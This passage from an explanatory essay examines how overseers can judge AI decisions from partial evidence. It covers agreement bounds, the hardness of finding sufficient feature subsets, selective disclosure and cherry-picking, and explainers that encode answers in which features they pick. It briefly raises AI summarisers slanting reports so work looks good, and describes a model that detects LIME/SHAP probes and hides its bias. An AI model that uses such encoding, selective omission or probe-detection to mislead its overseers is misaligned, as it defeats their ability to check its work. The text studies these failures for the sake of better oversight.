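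### When agreement implies accuracy

In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) work out when two people who have read different parts of a file and reached the same estimate are justified in reading no further. In their model, two honest people want to estimate a quantity *Y* between 0 and 1. They start from the same prior, each has a private signal, and both reason by Bayes' rule. Robert Aumann observed in 1976 that such people can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their estimates. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that the number of bits they need to exchange to nearly agree depends on how closely they want to agree, not on how much they know.

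But Alice and Bob may agree on a poor estimate. Suppose each has seen a different fair coin toss, and *Y* is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match, which is parity with two features. Both estimate 1/2 and agree immediately, although their tosses together determine *Y*.

Let *a* and *b* be Alice's and Bob's final estimates, and let *μ* be the estimate they would make if they pooled their signals. Frongillo and colleagues say that the two agree to within *ε* if ¼E[(*a* − *b*)²] ≤ *ε*. Alice is accurate to within *δ* if E[(*a* − *μ*)²] ≤ *δ*, and likewise for Bob. They prove that if the signals are *rectangle substitutes*, any conversation that ends in agreement to within *ε* leaves both people accurate to within 10*ε*^(1/3).

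At any point, an outsider listening to the conversation could narrow Alice's signal to some set *S* and Bob's to some set *T*, and this pair of sets is a rectangle. Within every such rectangle, learning Alice's signal must reduce the expected squared error by no more for someone who already knows Bob's signal than for someone who doesn't. The signals must therefore be substitutes at the start and remain so whatever the conversation might reveal.

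Another of their examples shows that it is not enough for signals to be substitutes only at the start. Alice and Bob both see the same coin toss, and each also receives a private bit. The two bits match 90% of the time after heads and differ 90% of the time after tails. *Y* is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise. Seeing the coin reduces the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.09, and either person's signal alone achieves this, so the signals are substitutes at the start. Alice and Bob then agree exactly on the probability that *Y* is 1, which is 0.1 after heads and 0.9 after tails. But once the coin is known, the bits are pure complements, and pooling them would remove the remaining error of 0.09.

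The proof also explains the cube root. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into *N* short intervals. If Alice's and Bob's estimates are close, they usually fall in the same interval, so Bob would learn little from hearing which interval Alice's estimate is in. An outsider who knows that interval would change their estimate only slightly after learning the rest of Alice's signal, because the interval is short. Since the signals are substitutes, the rest of her signal would change Bob's estimate no more than that on average. Using more intervals reduces the error from the rest of the signal but increases the error from the interval, and the best compromise gives the cube root.

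This guarantee is numerically weak. Always guessing 1/2 is accurate to within 0.25, and the bound only improves on that when Alice's and Bob's estimates typically differ by less than 0.008. Frongillo and colleagues prove a much stronger bound for a specific conversation. If Alice and Bob each announce their first estimate, rounded to the nearest tenth, then under the same condition both are accurate to within 0.01, a typical distance of at most 0.1 from the pooled estimate. This holds however long the files behind their estimates are.

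The revealed features correspond to Alice's signal and the hidden features to Bob's. Suppose a judge sees only the revealed features, an honest colleague sees only the hidden ones, and they arrive at the same estimate. If the two sets of features are rectangle substitutes, the judge can stop reading and expect to be close to the full-information estimate. New evidence is then also unlikely to end the agreement. If the features are not rectangle substitutes, as Aaronson pointed out, two people may nearly agree for many rounds and then disagree sharply in the next.

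For yes-or-no verdicts, though, the condition always fails if the revealed and hidden parts are independent and the verdict is definite and depends on both. Independent parts satisfy the condition only when the pooled estimate is a sum of one contribution from each part. If both contributions vary, the sum takes at least three values, and a definite yes-or-no verdict has only two. The loan example with independent checks therefore fails the condition. The lines of an agent's log are probably far from independent, since one misdeed often leaves several traces, but that doesn't guarantee that they are substitutes in every rectangle.

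The theorem also assumes that people report their estimates honestly, so it doesn't cover opposed debaters or a broker on commission. It doesn't cover an outsider who only listens, either. If Alice and Bob have both read the same decisive page, they agree and are right before either speaks, but the listener hasn't yet learned anything from them.

The theorem's accuracy is an average over cases, which can hide disagreement about rare disasters. In one of Frongillo and colleagues' examples, Alice gives a catastrophe a probability of one in ten billion and Bob gives it one in a hundred, yet they nearly agree by squared distance. The theorem also has a version for Kullback–Leibler divergence, under which such a gap is large. That version has a slightly weaker bound and a substitutes condition stated in the same measure.

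### Finding the smallest subset

Finding a small sufficient subset, when one exists, is easy for a single linear rule, which adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold. We can calculate how far changing each feature could move the total toward the other verdict, then reveal features in order, starting with the largest possible move, until the remaining ones together can't change the verdict. In the earlier example with weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, the total was 6 and the threshold 5, so the hidden features may lower the total by at most 1. The first, third and fourth features could lower it by 5, 3 and 2, so we must reveal all three. The other two can't lower it, so they can stay hidden.

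A decision tree asks about one feature at a time and follows a branch after each answer. Checking a proposed subset is easy here too, because it is sufficient unless some branch fits the revealed features and ends in a different verdict. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) uses this check to find a minimal subset efficiently, dropping features one at a time as long as the rest remain sufficient. But a minimal subset may be much larger than the smallest sufficient one, which is NP-hard to find.

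NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

Even confirming that a given sufficient subset of a tree's features is the smallest is hard. *ExplAIner* (2026) shows this by adding *k* + 1 new features to a tree that form a sufficient subset by themselves. That subset is the smallest exactly when the original tree had no sufficient subset of *k* or fewer features, so a quick way to confirm it would also solve the hard problem of deciding whether the original tree had one.

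| Model | Check that a subset is sufficient | Find a smallest sufficient subset | Find a smallest delta-sufficient subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Efficient approximation for a relaxed version |
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Ensemble of trees | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | NP^PP-hard |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | NP^PP-hard |

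An ensemble combines the votes of several models. For ensembles and neural networks, even checking a proposed subset is hard, because any of a huge number of completions might change the verdict. When this check is coNP-complete, a single completion with the opposite verdict is enough to refute a wrong claim of sufficiency, but a correct claim may have no short proof. Σ₂ᴾ is one level above NP and covers problems that require searching for a solution when checking each candidate is already this hard. In NP^PP, checking a candidate involves counting completions.

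With a linear rule or a tree, an overseer can leave the search to a powerful, untrusted system and then check the result with little computation. The overseer can't rely on the check being that easy for neural networks in general.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, find that checking whether a subset is sufficient is coNP-complete even for an ensemble of two linear rules. One rule can test whether a total is at least some target and the other whether it is at most that target, so together they test whether it equals the target. Deciding whether some selection of numbers adds up to a given target is a classic NP-hard problem. With five linear rules, finding the smallest sufficient subset is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. For ensembles of trees, checking takes only polynomial time when the number of trees is fixed, and Bassan, Amir and colleagues recommend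 a few deep trees over many shallow ones.

Allowing a small chance of error makes subsets smaller but harder to find. For decision trees, Arenas and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm finds even a *minimal* delta-sufficient subset unless P = NP. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) collect further negative results in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*. For both trees and neural networks with *d* features, it is NP-hard to find a delta-sufficient subset whose size is within a factor of *d*^(1 − *α*) of the smallest, for any *α* above 0. When *α* is small, even that would be almost no guarantee, since no subset has more than *d* features. The main exception Koriche and colleagues know of is for linear rules, where Subercaseaux and colleagues relax the problem by letting delta miss its target slightly.

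### What the hardness results assume

Every result in the table that rules out a polynomial-time algorithm assumes P ≠ NP, which nearly all researchers believe but nobody has proved. It is a further assumption that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are strictly harder than NP-complete ones.

A judge with a budget of five could try every set of five features. With 100 features there are about 75 million such sets, which is feasible if each check is quick, but with 1,000 features there are about 8 trillion. Koriche and colleagues cite a result that makes a general shortcut unlikely even for a restricted kind of neural network. The problem is W[2]-hard, which means that the power of *n* in the running time must keep growing with the budget unless the complexity classes FPT and W[2] are equal. Some of Bassan, Amir and colleagues' results for ensembles rest on the similar assumption that FPT differs from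 W[1].

None of these results directly assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Sharper lower bounds that assumed it, such as claims that a search must take exponential time, are therefore no longer supported by it. The hypothesis would also have implied that FPT and W[1] differ; they may still differ, but the hypothesis can no longer be used to argue for it. P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial time, so an algorithm for these problems could still be far faster than trying every subset.

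Hardness results also concern the worst case, and approximate methods can do well on ordinary cases. Koriche and colleagues want to minimize the chance that a matching case gets a different verdict, but they work with a substitute error that is easier to estimate from samples. They prove that the first is at most (1 + *e*^(−*σ*))^*k* times the second, where *k* is the number of features in the explanation and *σ* controls how closely the sampled cases resemble the actual one. For five features, the factor is 32 if the samples are completely random, but below 2 if each feature differs from the actual case only about 12% of the time. An exact solver found provably optimal explanations for the sampled problem within seconds on small and medium datasets. The drawback is that the guarantee covers mainly cases close to the actual one.

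### One file or every file

Choosing a list of features to read in every case is easier than choosing the best features for one case. Bassan and colleagues trace the difference to how delta changes when a feature is added. For a single case, an extra true feature can lower delta, so removing features one at a time may stop before reaching a minimal set. The average delta over all cases never falls when a feature is added. So if no single removal is acceptable, no larger removal is either, and the same procedure ends at a minimal set.

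Because of this, a minimal list that covers every case can be found in polynomial time for a decision tree with independent features. The same is true for any model that runs in polynomial time, if the distribution comes from a fixed archive of cases. When the list only has to cover one case, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a minimal one for trees, ensembles or neural networks unless P = NP.

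The smallest sufficient set of features can be harder to approximate for one case than for all cases together. If the archive is fixed and the features are independent, adding the most useful feature at each step produces a set that works for every case and is at most a constant factor larger than the smallest such set. For one case, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP, even if the archive contains a single file.

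Working out which fields of a standard form to read is thus much easier for an overseer than working out which lines matter in a particular log. But a fixed list of what to read suits loan applications better than agents' logs, where the decisive line may be in a different place each time.

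## What does the choice of features itself tell the judge?

When the decisive line is in a different place in every log, someone has to choose lines for each case, and that choice is evidence too. In the loan example, if the judge opens two of the five checks at random and finds two passes, the probability that the loan deserves approval is 7/8, or 0.875. If a broker on commission instead picks the two checks, and shows two passes whenever the applicant has them, the probability is 16/26, about 0.62, because 26 of the 32 equally likely patterns contain at least two passes and 16 of those deserve approval.

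Both posteriors are correct. The first follows from learning that two particular checks were passes, and the second follows from learning that the broker could find two passes to show. They differ because of the ten patterns with exactly two passes. In each of these, a judge who opens two checks at random finds both passes one time in ten, while the broker always shows them.

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern discuss when a judge can safely ignore how the evidence was selected. The evidence must be equally likely to reach the judge in every case that fits it, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random. Opening two checks at random meets this condition, because each pair has a one-in-ten chance of being opened whatever the file contains. A broker who picks two at random from the passes does not meet it, because the broker is more likely to show a given passing pair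 when fewer checks pass. The broker shows checks one and two with certainty if they are the only passes, but with probability 1/3 if there are three passes, 1/6 if there are four and 1/10 if there are five.

The Monty Hall puzzle works the same way. A contestant picks door 1 of three, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat. If the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3, but if it is behind door 1, the host can open either door 2 or door 3. If the host chooses at random in that case, the car is twice as likely to be behind door 2 as behind door 1.

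Sometimes no selection rule meets the condition. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives the example of a die, where someone who has seen the roll announces either that it is between 1 and 4 or that it is between 3 and 6. To meet the condition, the speaker would have to make the first announcement as often after a 3 as after a 1, which means always, and the second as often after a 3 as after a 5, which also means always. The speaker can't do both, so a listener who simply crosses out the excluded numbers will go wrong on at least one of the announcements.

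The judge may also not know which rule the broker uses to choose the checks. Say the broker shows that checks one and two passed. If the broker always shows the first two passes in the file, any of the other three checks could still be a pass, and the probability is 0.875 again. If the broker always shows the last two passes, the other three must be failures, and the probability is zero. A judge who knows only that the broker shows two passes whenever possible can therefore put the probability anywhere from 0 to 0.875, where the upper end is the figure the judge would get by ignoring how the checks were selected.

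### Reading silence as bad news

Suspicion can also help the judge. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data about a product but cannot misreport any. The buyer buys more the better the product seems, and the salesman earns more commission the more he sells. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something and assumes the worst about it, the salesman's best policy is to disclose everything. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) is the other original source of this argument.

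To see the steps, suppose the broker can show the whole file, and the lender lends more the more passes it expects.

1. If no broker showed anything, the lender would expect 2.5 passes from every applicant. Brokers whose applicants have three or more would do better by opening the file.
2. The silent brokers would then have applicants with two passes or fewer, who average 1.56. Brokers with two passes would now open the file.
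3. That leaves applicants with one pass or none, who average 0.83, so brokers with one pass would open the file too.
4. Silence now means no passes at all.

Economists call this *unravelling*. The same reasoning applies within a file. If the judge counts every blank as a failure, the broker gains by showing every pass and loses nothing by showing the failures. The judge then reaches the same verdict as with full information, even though the broker cares only about the commission.

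### When nobody knows how much evidence there is

Unravelling requires the judge to know that the broker has the file. Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) showed that it stops partway if the sender may have no evidence, as Gao (2023) recounts in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*. Suppose half of all brokers never receive the file and cannot prove that they lack it. A silent broker may then have nothing to show, so the lender still expects about 2.19 passes from the applicant, and brokers whose files show two passes or fewer stay silent. If 90% of brokers have the file, the lender expects only about 1.45 passes when a broker is silent, so brokers with two passes disclose them, while those with one or none still stay silent.

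Gao extends this to large collections of data, where the sender can drop any observations but cannot invent new ones. Suppose a reliable supplier's products pass 90% of tests and an unreliable supplier's pass 60%. An unreliable supplier with 900 results has 540 passes and 360 failures. If it reports all the passes and only 60 failures, its 600 results look exactly like a reliable supplier's complete record. In Gao's model the judge knows this happens and discounts the record accordingly. This hurts reliable suppliers and those with little data, whom the judge doubts even though they disclose everything, and benefits unreliable suppliers with a lot of data.

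If the judge knew there were 900 results, the trick would fail, and full disclosure would return in Gao's model. An overseer who learns the length of an agent's log from an independent source can presumably block the same trick, at least if there is room to read the whole log.

Jiang's *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2022) models a new hedge fund that trades privately for a while and then shows investors its recent returns. The fund can leave out a bad early stretch because nobody outside knows when trading began. Some funds in the model nevertheless disclose early losses that they could have cut. If every fund with a losing record disclosed nothing, disclosing nothing would look so bad that funds with only slightly bad records would prefer to show them. Jiang also describes a model by Dziuda in which some senders are honest and reveal everything, so strategic senders include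 unfavourable evidence to pass for honest ones. Because strategic senders in both models may disclose unfavourable evidence, a few damaging items in a selection are only weak evidence of candour.

Selection can get more severe when evidence passes through many people. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) models a chain in which each person sees one new signal, usually receives the signals that the previous person passed on, and chooses which to pass to the next. Everyone wants the next person to be optimistic. In equilibria that meet either of two plausibility conditions, people conceal everything except the most favourable kind of signal as the chance of a lost message shrinks to zero. Each good signal also reveals another stretch of time in which people may have dropped bad ones, and those stretches get longer when fewer messages are lost. In Dye's model,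 by contrast, a sender who is more likely to have evidence conceals less. An overseer who reads AI summaries of other AI summaries could face the same problem as people in the chain if each summariser has a reason to make the work look good.

### Limited room, coarse decisions and unknown motives

The judge's budget also matters, because a blank is not suspicious when the budget was too small to fill it. The table gives the share of loan verdicts a judge gets right if it knows how the checks were chosen and approves whenever approval is more likely than not to be correct. The broker shows as many passes as the budget allows, picking among them at random.

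| Checks the judge can see | Chosen at random | Chosen by the broker |
|---|---|---|
| One | 69% | 53% |
| Two | 69% | 69% |
| Three | 81% | 100% |

With a budget of one, the broker can find a pass in 31 of the 32 patterns, so seeing one means almost nothing. With three, the broker can fill the budget with passes exactly when the loan deserves approval. Two passes and a failure, which would make an unsuspecting judge 75% confident in approval, now prove that the broker had no third pass. The biased selector is then better for the judge than chance. (Gao cites work by Fishman and Hagerty and by Di Tillio and colleagues on when this happens more generally.)

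With a budget of two, the broker's selection doesn't reduce the judge's accuracy, because the judge approves on two passes either way. But the judge should be less confident in that approval when the broker chose the features. A lender who requires 80% confidence would approve if the two passes were chosen at random, but refuse if the broker chose them.

Milgrom's buyer can also buy slightly more when the evidence is slightly better, whereas many overseers can only approve or reject. In *Withholding Verifiable Information*, Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) show how such a yes-or-no decision lets a seller withhold information even when it could disclose everything. In one of their examples, quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the seller profits only if the buyer expects a quality of at least 3/4. Every seller with a quality above 1/2 discloses only that its quality is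 above 1/2. These sellers have an average quality of 3/4, so the buyer buys, and a seller with a quality of 0.9 has no reason to say more. The seller profits half the time, compared with a quarter if buyers knew the quality.

The loan example has a similar equilibrium in which brokers show a single pass. The judge approves all 31 patterns with a pass because more than half of them, 16, deserve approval, so the other 15 approvals are wrong. In another equilibrium, the judge refuses anyone who shows fewer than three passes, and every verdict is right. Shishkin and colleagues find that the same situation can support both full revelation and extensive withholding. An overseer therefore has good reason to announce a demanding standard of proof beforehand and keep to it.

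Counting blanks as failures works only against someone who wants approval. A rival who wants the loan refused can get a file with five passes rejected by showing nothing. If the rival has to show two checks and shows failures whenever possible, two passes prove that the applicant passed all five. The same two passes are worth 0.62 from the broker, so the judge needs to know the explainer's motive to interpret them.

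### Advocacy by software

Explanation software can select features the way the broker does, even with no stake in the verdict. Methods such as SHAP and LIME score features by how much they support one answer, so they tend to leave out features that count against it. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) illustrate this in *Don't be fooled* with a hospital note saying that a patient "denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55% risk of readmission, but without the word "denies" the risk could look like 80%.

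If the software is given the true answer and selects features that support it, those features can predict that answer better than the full record can. This can't happen on average if the software has only the model's predicted answer, but in individual cases that answer may still look likelier than it should. The paper recommends choosing features that keep the probabilities of all the answers close to what the full record implies.

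### Putting the answer in the selection

A cooperative explainer can also fail in the opposite way, by conveying too much through its choice of feature. Suppose the explainer and the judge agree that revealing check one means "approve" and revealing check two means "refuse". The judge is then right every time after seeing one check, without looking at whether it passed. Someone who didn't know the code and went by the check's result alone would be right 69% of the time. This is *encoding*, and it makes the revealed feature useless as a safeguard, because the judge has no way to notice when the explainer is mistaken or dishonest and the verdict is therefore wrong.

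Two programs can develop such a code in training without anyone intending it. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that train two networks together in *Have We Learned to Explain?* A selector receives the whole input and reveals some features, and a predictor receives only those features and predicts the answer. Training rewards correct answers and, in some methods, penalizes each feature revealed. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the full input determines the answer and there are at least as many features as possible answers, the best pair of networks under such a penalty reveals *at most one* feature. The selector computes the answer and encodes it in the position of the revealed feature.

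Jethani and colleagues found this in practice with images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels and ten possible answers. A method called L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. To measure how well the pixels themselves predict the digit, they trained a separate predictor on random subsets of pixels, a test they call EVAL-X. A random choice of pixels can't encode the answer, so this predictor could learn only from the pixels' values and positions in ordinary images.

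| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the separate predictor |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Blind guessing would give about 10%, so L2X's pixels were almost useless by themselves. REAL-X is Jethani and colleagues' own method, which trains its predictor on random subsets from the start, and BASE-X is a version without that training. Results were similar on chest X-rays, where L2X's accuracy in detecting enlarged hearts fell from 75% to 54%, close to the 50% or so expected from guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods by whether the visible parts of 50 X-rays were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and L2X 3.57, so the test agreed with human judges, at least here.

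Encoding can be subtler when one feature determines which others matter. In an example from the same paper, a patient has chest pain and takes a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury. The result determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. An explainer could reveal only the more informative image. That image is real evidence, but the choice of image also conveys the hidden blood test result.

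### Tests for encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, say that an explanation encodes if learning that the explainer selected the revealed features changes the probability of the answer for a judge who already knows their values. In their example, *a*, *b* and *c* are fair coin tosses. The answer matches *a* 90% of the time if *c* is 1, and matches *b* 90% of the time if *c* is 0. The explainer reveals *a* in the first case and *b* in the second. A judge who sees *a* and knows this rule can be 90% confident that the answer matches it, but the value of *a* alone justifies only 70% confidence.

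Puli and colleagues use this example to check the existing tests. As they describe them, ROAR and FRESH remove the revealed features and measure how well the rest predict the answer. If the rest predict nothing, the explanation gets the top score. Here the explainer always reveals the one toss that matters, so the other two predict nothing and the encoding explanation gets the top score.

EVAL-X does better. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But that score may require more features than the budget allows, and when no explanation within the budget can reach it, one that encodes can score higher than one that doesn't. With a budget of one feature, revealing whichever of *a* and *b* matters scores higher than always revealing *c*, which by itself predicts nothing.

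Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score for any information about the answer that the choice of features adds to their values. If the penalty is large enough, an encoding explanation scores lower than a non-encoding one. When there are two equally likely answers, a non-encoding explanation can't score below −0.69, the score a judge would get by always giving each answer a probability of one half, so a lower score is a warning sign of encoding. But the test depends on estimated probabilities, and a large penalty magnifies errors in those estimates.

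STRIPE-X detected encoding in REAL-X's selections. Puli and colleagues built images in which a coloured patch determined whether the upper or the lower animal picture counted, and allowed REAL-X to reveal only one patch out of four. It revealed the picture that counted every time and never the colour. In the 2021 tests, without such a tight limit, REAL-X had always included the feature that determined which others mattered. Encoding returned when REAL-X could not reveal both the colour and the picture.

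Puli and colleagues also tested Llama 3, a language model, on short film reviews. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, then ended either with "that is it" or with an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked the model to judge the review and select *all* the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the ending that determined which adjective applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78. A reader who sees only the selected adjective, such as "hollow", will probably get the verdict right, but has to trust that the model was correct to apply that word to the film.

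### Selection without leakage

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) works out when a judge learns nothing from the choice of features beyond their revealed values. For this to hold, the probability of choosing a set of features must depend only on the values in that set, not on the hidden values or the answer. This is essentially the condition in *Updating Probabilities*, and both the broker and the cooperative code-user violate it.

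Oosterhuis and colleagues' method, SUWR, meets the condition by revealing features in steps. At each step it selects a new feature or stops, based only on the values already revealed, and it never takes a feature back. They prove that this way of selecting features leaks nothing. They also conjecture that when every combination of values is possible, all leak-free selection works this way.

The drawback is that the explainer gives up the advantage of having seen the whole file. In the loan example, a selector who works through the checks one by one until three agree needs 4.125 checks on average, while an explainer who has seen all five results always needs only three.

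A judge who only needs the verdict doesn't have to know how the explainer chooses features, as long as the revealed features are enough to settle it. An informed explainer's choice of which three passes to reveal may tell the judge something about the other two checks, but the three passes already establish that the loan deserves approval, so the choice can't add anything about the verdict. If the budget is too small for a sufficient subset, the judge has to know how the explainer chooses.

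## Can explanations be cherry-picked, and can anyone tell?

Many explainers use *feature attribution* to choose what to show the judge. They score every feature for its contribution to a model's output, as SHAP and LIME do, and show the top few. Different reasonable choices of method and settings can put different features at the top, even though the scores look like measurements of the model.

Suppose a lender's model awards one point for every €1,000 of income and ten points for every year in the current job. An applicant earns €40,000 and has had the same job for three years. The *simple gradient* method scores a feature by how much the total would change if that feature rose by one unit. *Integrated gradients* compares the applicant with a reference case, called the baseline. For a model that only adds up points, it scores a feature as the points the applicant gets for it minus the points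 the baseline gets for it.

| Method | Score for income | Score for years in job |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 1 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 40 | 30 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of €38,000 and one year | 2 | 20 |

A judge shown only one feature would see income if the lender used a baseline of zero, and years in the job otherwise. None of these scores is a mistake. The units matter too. If the lender recorded income in units of €100,000, the simple gradient would rank income first, by 100 to 10.

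The explainer can also vary the number of samples, the random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) or the model itself. Carter and colleagues' two image networks had the same design, yet the pixels that were enough for one were mostly not enough for the other. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call such conflicts the disagreement problem, which earlier researchers had found between methods and between runs of the same method. They add that nobody agrees on how to measure an explanation's quality, so there is no accepted way to decide which of two conflicting explanations is better.

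### Tiny changes to the input

An attribution can also change a lot when the case barely changes. Suppose a model scores applicants by the larger of two numbers, one for income and one for savings. An applicant with 51 for income and 50 for savings gets a score of 51, and the simple gradient gives all the credit to income. An applicant with 50 for income and 51 for savings also gets 51, but the gradient gives all the credit to savings.

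Neural networks have many bends of this kind. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and searched for nearly invisible changes that would alter the explanation but not the label. In each of 300 small steps, their program adjusted the pixel values in whatever direction changed the importance scores most, with a cap on how far any pixel could shift from its original value. Of the versions that still got the original label, it kept the one whose explanation had changed most. One variant of the attack lowered the scores of the most important pixels, and another drew the highlighting toward a region the attacker chose.

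All three attribution methods tested, including simple gradients and integrated gradients, gave dramatically different explanations after such changes. In the examples, the highlighting moved to parts of the picture that a person wouldn't consider relevant. The model's answer stayed the same, unlike in the example where the goldfish became an axolotl. A doctor who used the highlighting to decide where to take a biopsy could therefore choose the wrong place even if the diagnosis was correct.

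That attack needs someone who can alter the input. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) measured how much explanations change when the input changes slightly at random. They used three datasets, covering loan applicants, defendants seeking bail and adults of various incomes. From each they drew 100 test cases, and they made 50 slightly altered copies of every case. They compared six attribution methods and a control that assigned importance at random. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best, by an average of 12.7% on the measures that take the model's internal representations into account.

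Agarwal and colleagues also point out that unstable explanations can be faithful. A network may reach the same answer for two similar cases by different internal routes, and a faithful explanation should then differ too. So they measure changes in the explanation against changes inside the model as well as changes in the input. But even a faithful explanation doesn't help a judge much if the reason it gives for an approval depends on a rounding error in the applicant's income.

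### A model that behaves differently when probed

The methods LIME and SHAP need no access to a model's workings. They make many altered copies of a case, run the model *f* on each copy *x′*, and fit a simple linear rule *g* to the results by minimising

Σ [*f(x′)* − *g(x′)*]² × *π(x′)* + *Ω(g)*.

Here *π* gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and *Ω* penalises complicated rules. The weights in *g* become the feature scores.

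Many of the altered copies don't resemble any real case. Changing one field at a time might produce a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this to hide a biased model. They trained a second program to tell real records from altered copies. It sent real records to the biased model and anything that looked like an altered copy to a harmless rule.

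For 1,000 German loan applicants, the biased model used only gender, and the harmless rule used loan payments relative to income. For 6,172 defendants in Florida and 1,994 American communities, the biased models used only race. Slack and colleagues report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag gender or race as important in any test case. The explanations were accurate in a sense, because they described how the combined system treated the altered copies, but the system would not be used to make decisions about those copies.

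A regulator could have caught these particular models without seeing any explanations. The model for defendants labelled every African-American high-risk and nobody else, which would be obvious from a list of its real decisions sorted by race. A model that used race only in borderline cases would be harder to catch this way.

*SHLIME* (2025) studies the same attack in order to foil it. Making the altered copies more realistic, as Xing and Lagniez do for point clouds, should also help, since the attack works only if the model can recognise these copies as probes. But Hinns and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it is impossible in general to rule out *fairwashing*, the use of explanations to make a model look fairer than it is.

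### Choosing among true explanations

A dishonest lender may not need to tamper with anything if it can choose among several true explanations. Hinns and colleagues study this for *counterfactual explanations*, which tell a person what difference in their case would have changed the model's decision. In their example, a lender turns down a woman and tells her that she would have been accepted if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man. The lender had said it preferred explanations with fewer changes, so by its own standard it should have given her the second one.

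Their definition of *cherry-picking* uses a set of models, a set of explanation methods, and a utility function that ranks explanations. Running every method on every model for a given case produces the admissible explanations. A reported explanation is cherry-picked if it does not rank first among them, with ties broken by a rule fixed in advance. Motive does not matter, so a lender who reports the second-best explanation by accident has also cherry-picked. The definition also assumes the ranking was settled before anyone saw the explanations.

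A lender can get around that assumption. In another of their examples, a model refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Five counterfactuals would reverse the decision, and these two matter most:

| The model would have approved | Features changed | Distance from the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| A man with an income of €28,000 | 2 | 1.044 |
| A 31-year-old woman with a permanent job and an income of €26,000 | 3 | 1.025 |

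If fewer changes are better, the lender should report the first. But a lender who wants to keep gender out of the explanation can look at the list, then decide to rank by distance and report the second as the best of the five. Distance is a respectable criterion (each feature is rescaled first so that euros and years are comparable). Hinns and colleagues use the term *omittance* for disclosing a procedure that justifies the explanation while leaving out the one that actually produced it.

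### What an auditor can detect

How much an auditor can find out depends on access. With *full procedural access*, the auditor has the code, the models, the methods, the ranking and all the random seeds. With *partial procedural access*, the auditor lacks some of these, such as the seeds or the model. With *explanation-only access*, the auditor has only the explanations. Even full access covers only the procedure that the lender says it used.

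Hinns and colleagues tested the first two levels on the Adult dataset, census records that researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They used the random version of a program called DiCE to generate counterfactuals for a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. This version swaps one randomly chosen feature for the value in someone else's record, then tries two features, then more, until the prediction changes. It returns the first set of swaps that works, so a different random seed often gives a different explanation.

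In the full-access test, the provider ran DiCE with ten seeds for each of ten people and secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to have ranked by distance, an auditor who reran the code could see that some explanations were not the closest available. When the provider claimed to have ranked by the number of changes, the auditor found nothing wrong, because for each of the ten people an explanation that avoided those three features tied for the fewest changes. The auditor had to check 100 people before finding eight whose explanations were worse than they should have been.

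An auditor with full access will thus catch this provider if they check enough cases. If eight cases in 100 would expose the provider, a random sample of ten would miss all eight about 42% of the time. It is harder to catch a provider who finds a stated ranking that fits every case the auditor will look at.

For partial access, Hinns and colleagues asked whether cherry-picking shows up in the usual measures of quality. They tried 50 seeds for the model and 50 for DiCE, running each once with every feature open to change and once with the sensitive ones excluded. They averaged each of the 200 runs over the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the restricted search needed fewer changes per explanation, even though it had fewer features to work with. DiCE stops at its first success, and excluding some features can steer it away from pointless swaps. Distance varied in a similar way,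 as did plausibility, which is how closely a counterfactual resembles a real person. Switching to another version of DiCE made more difference than changing the seed.

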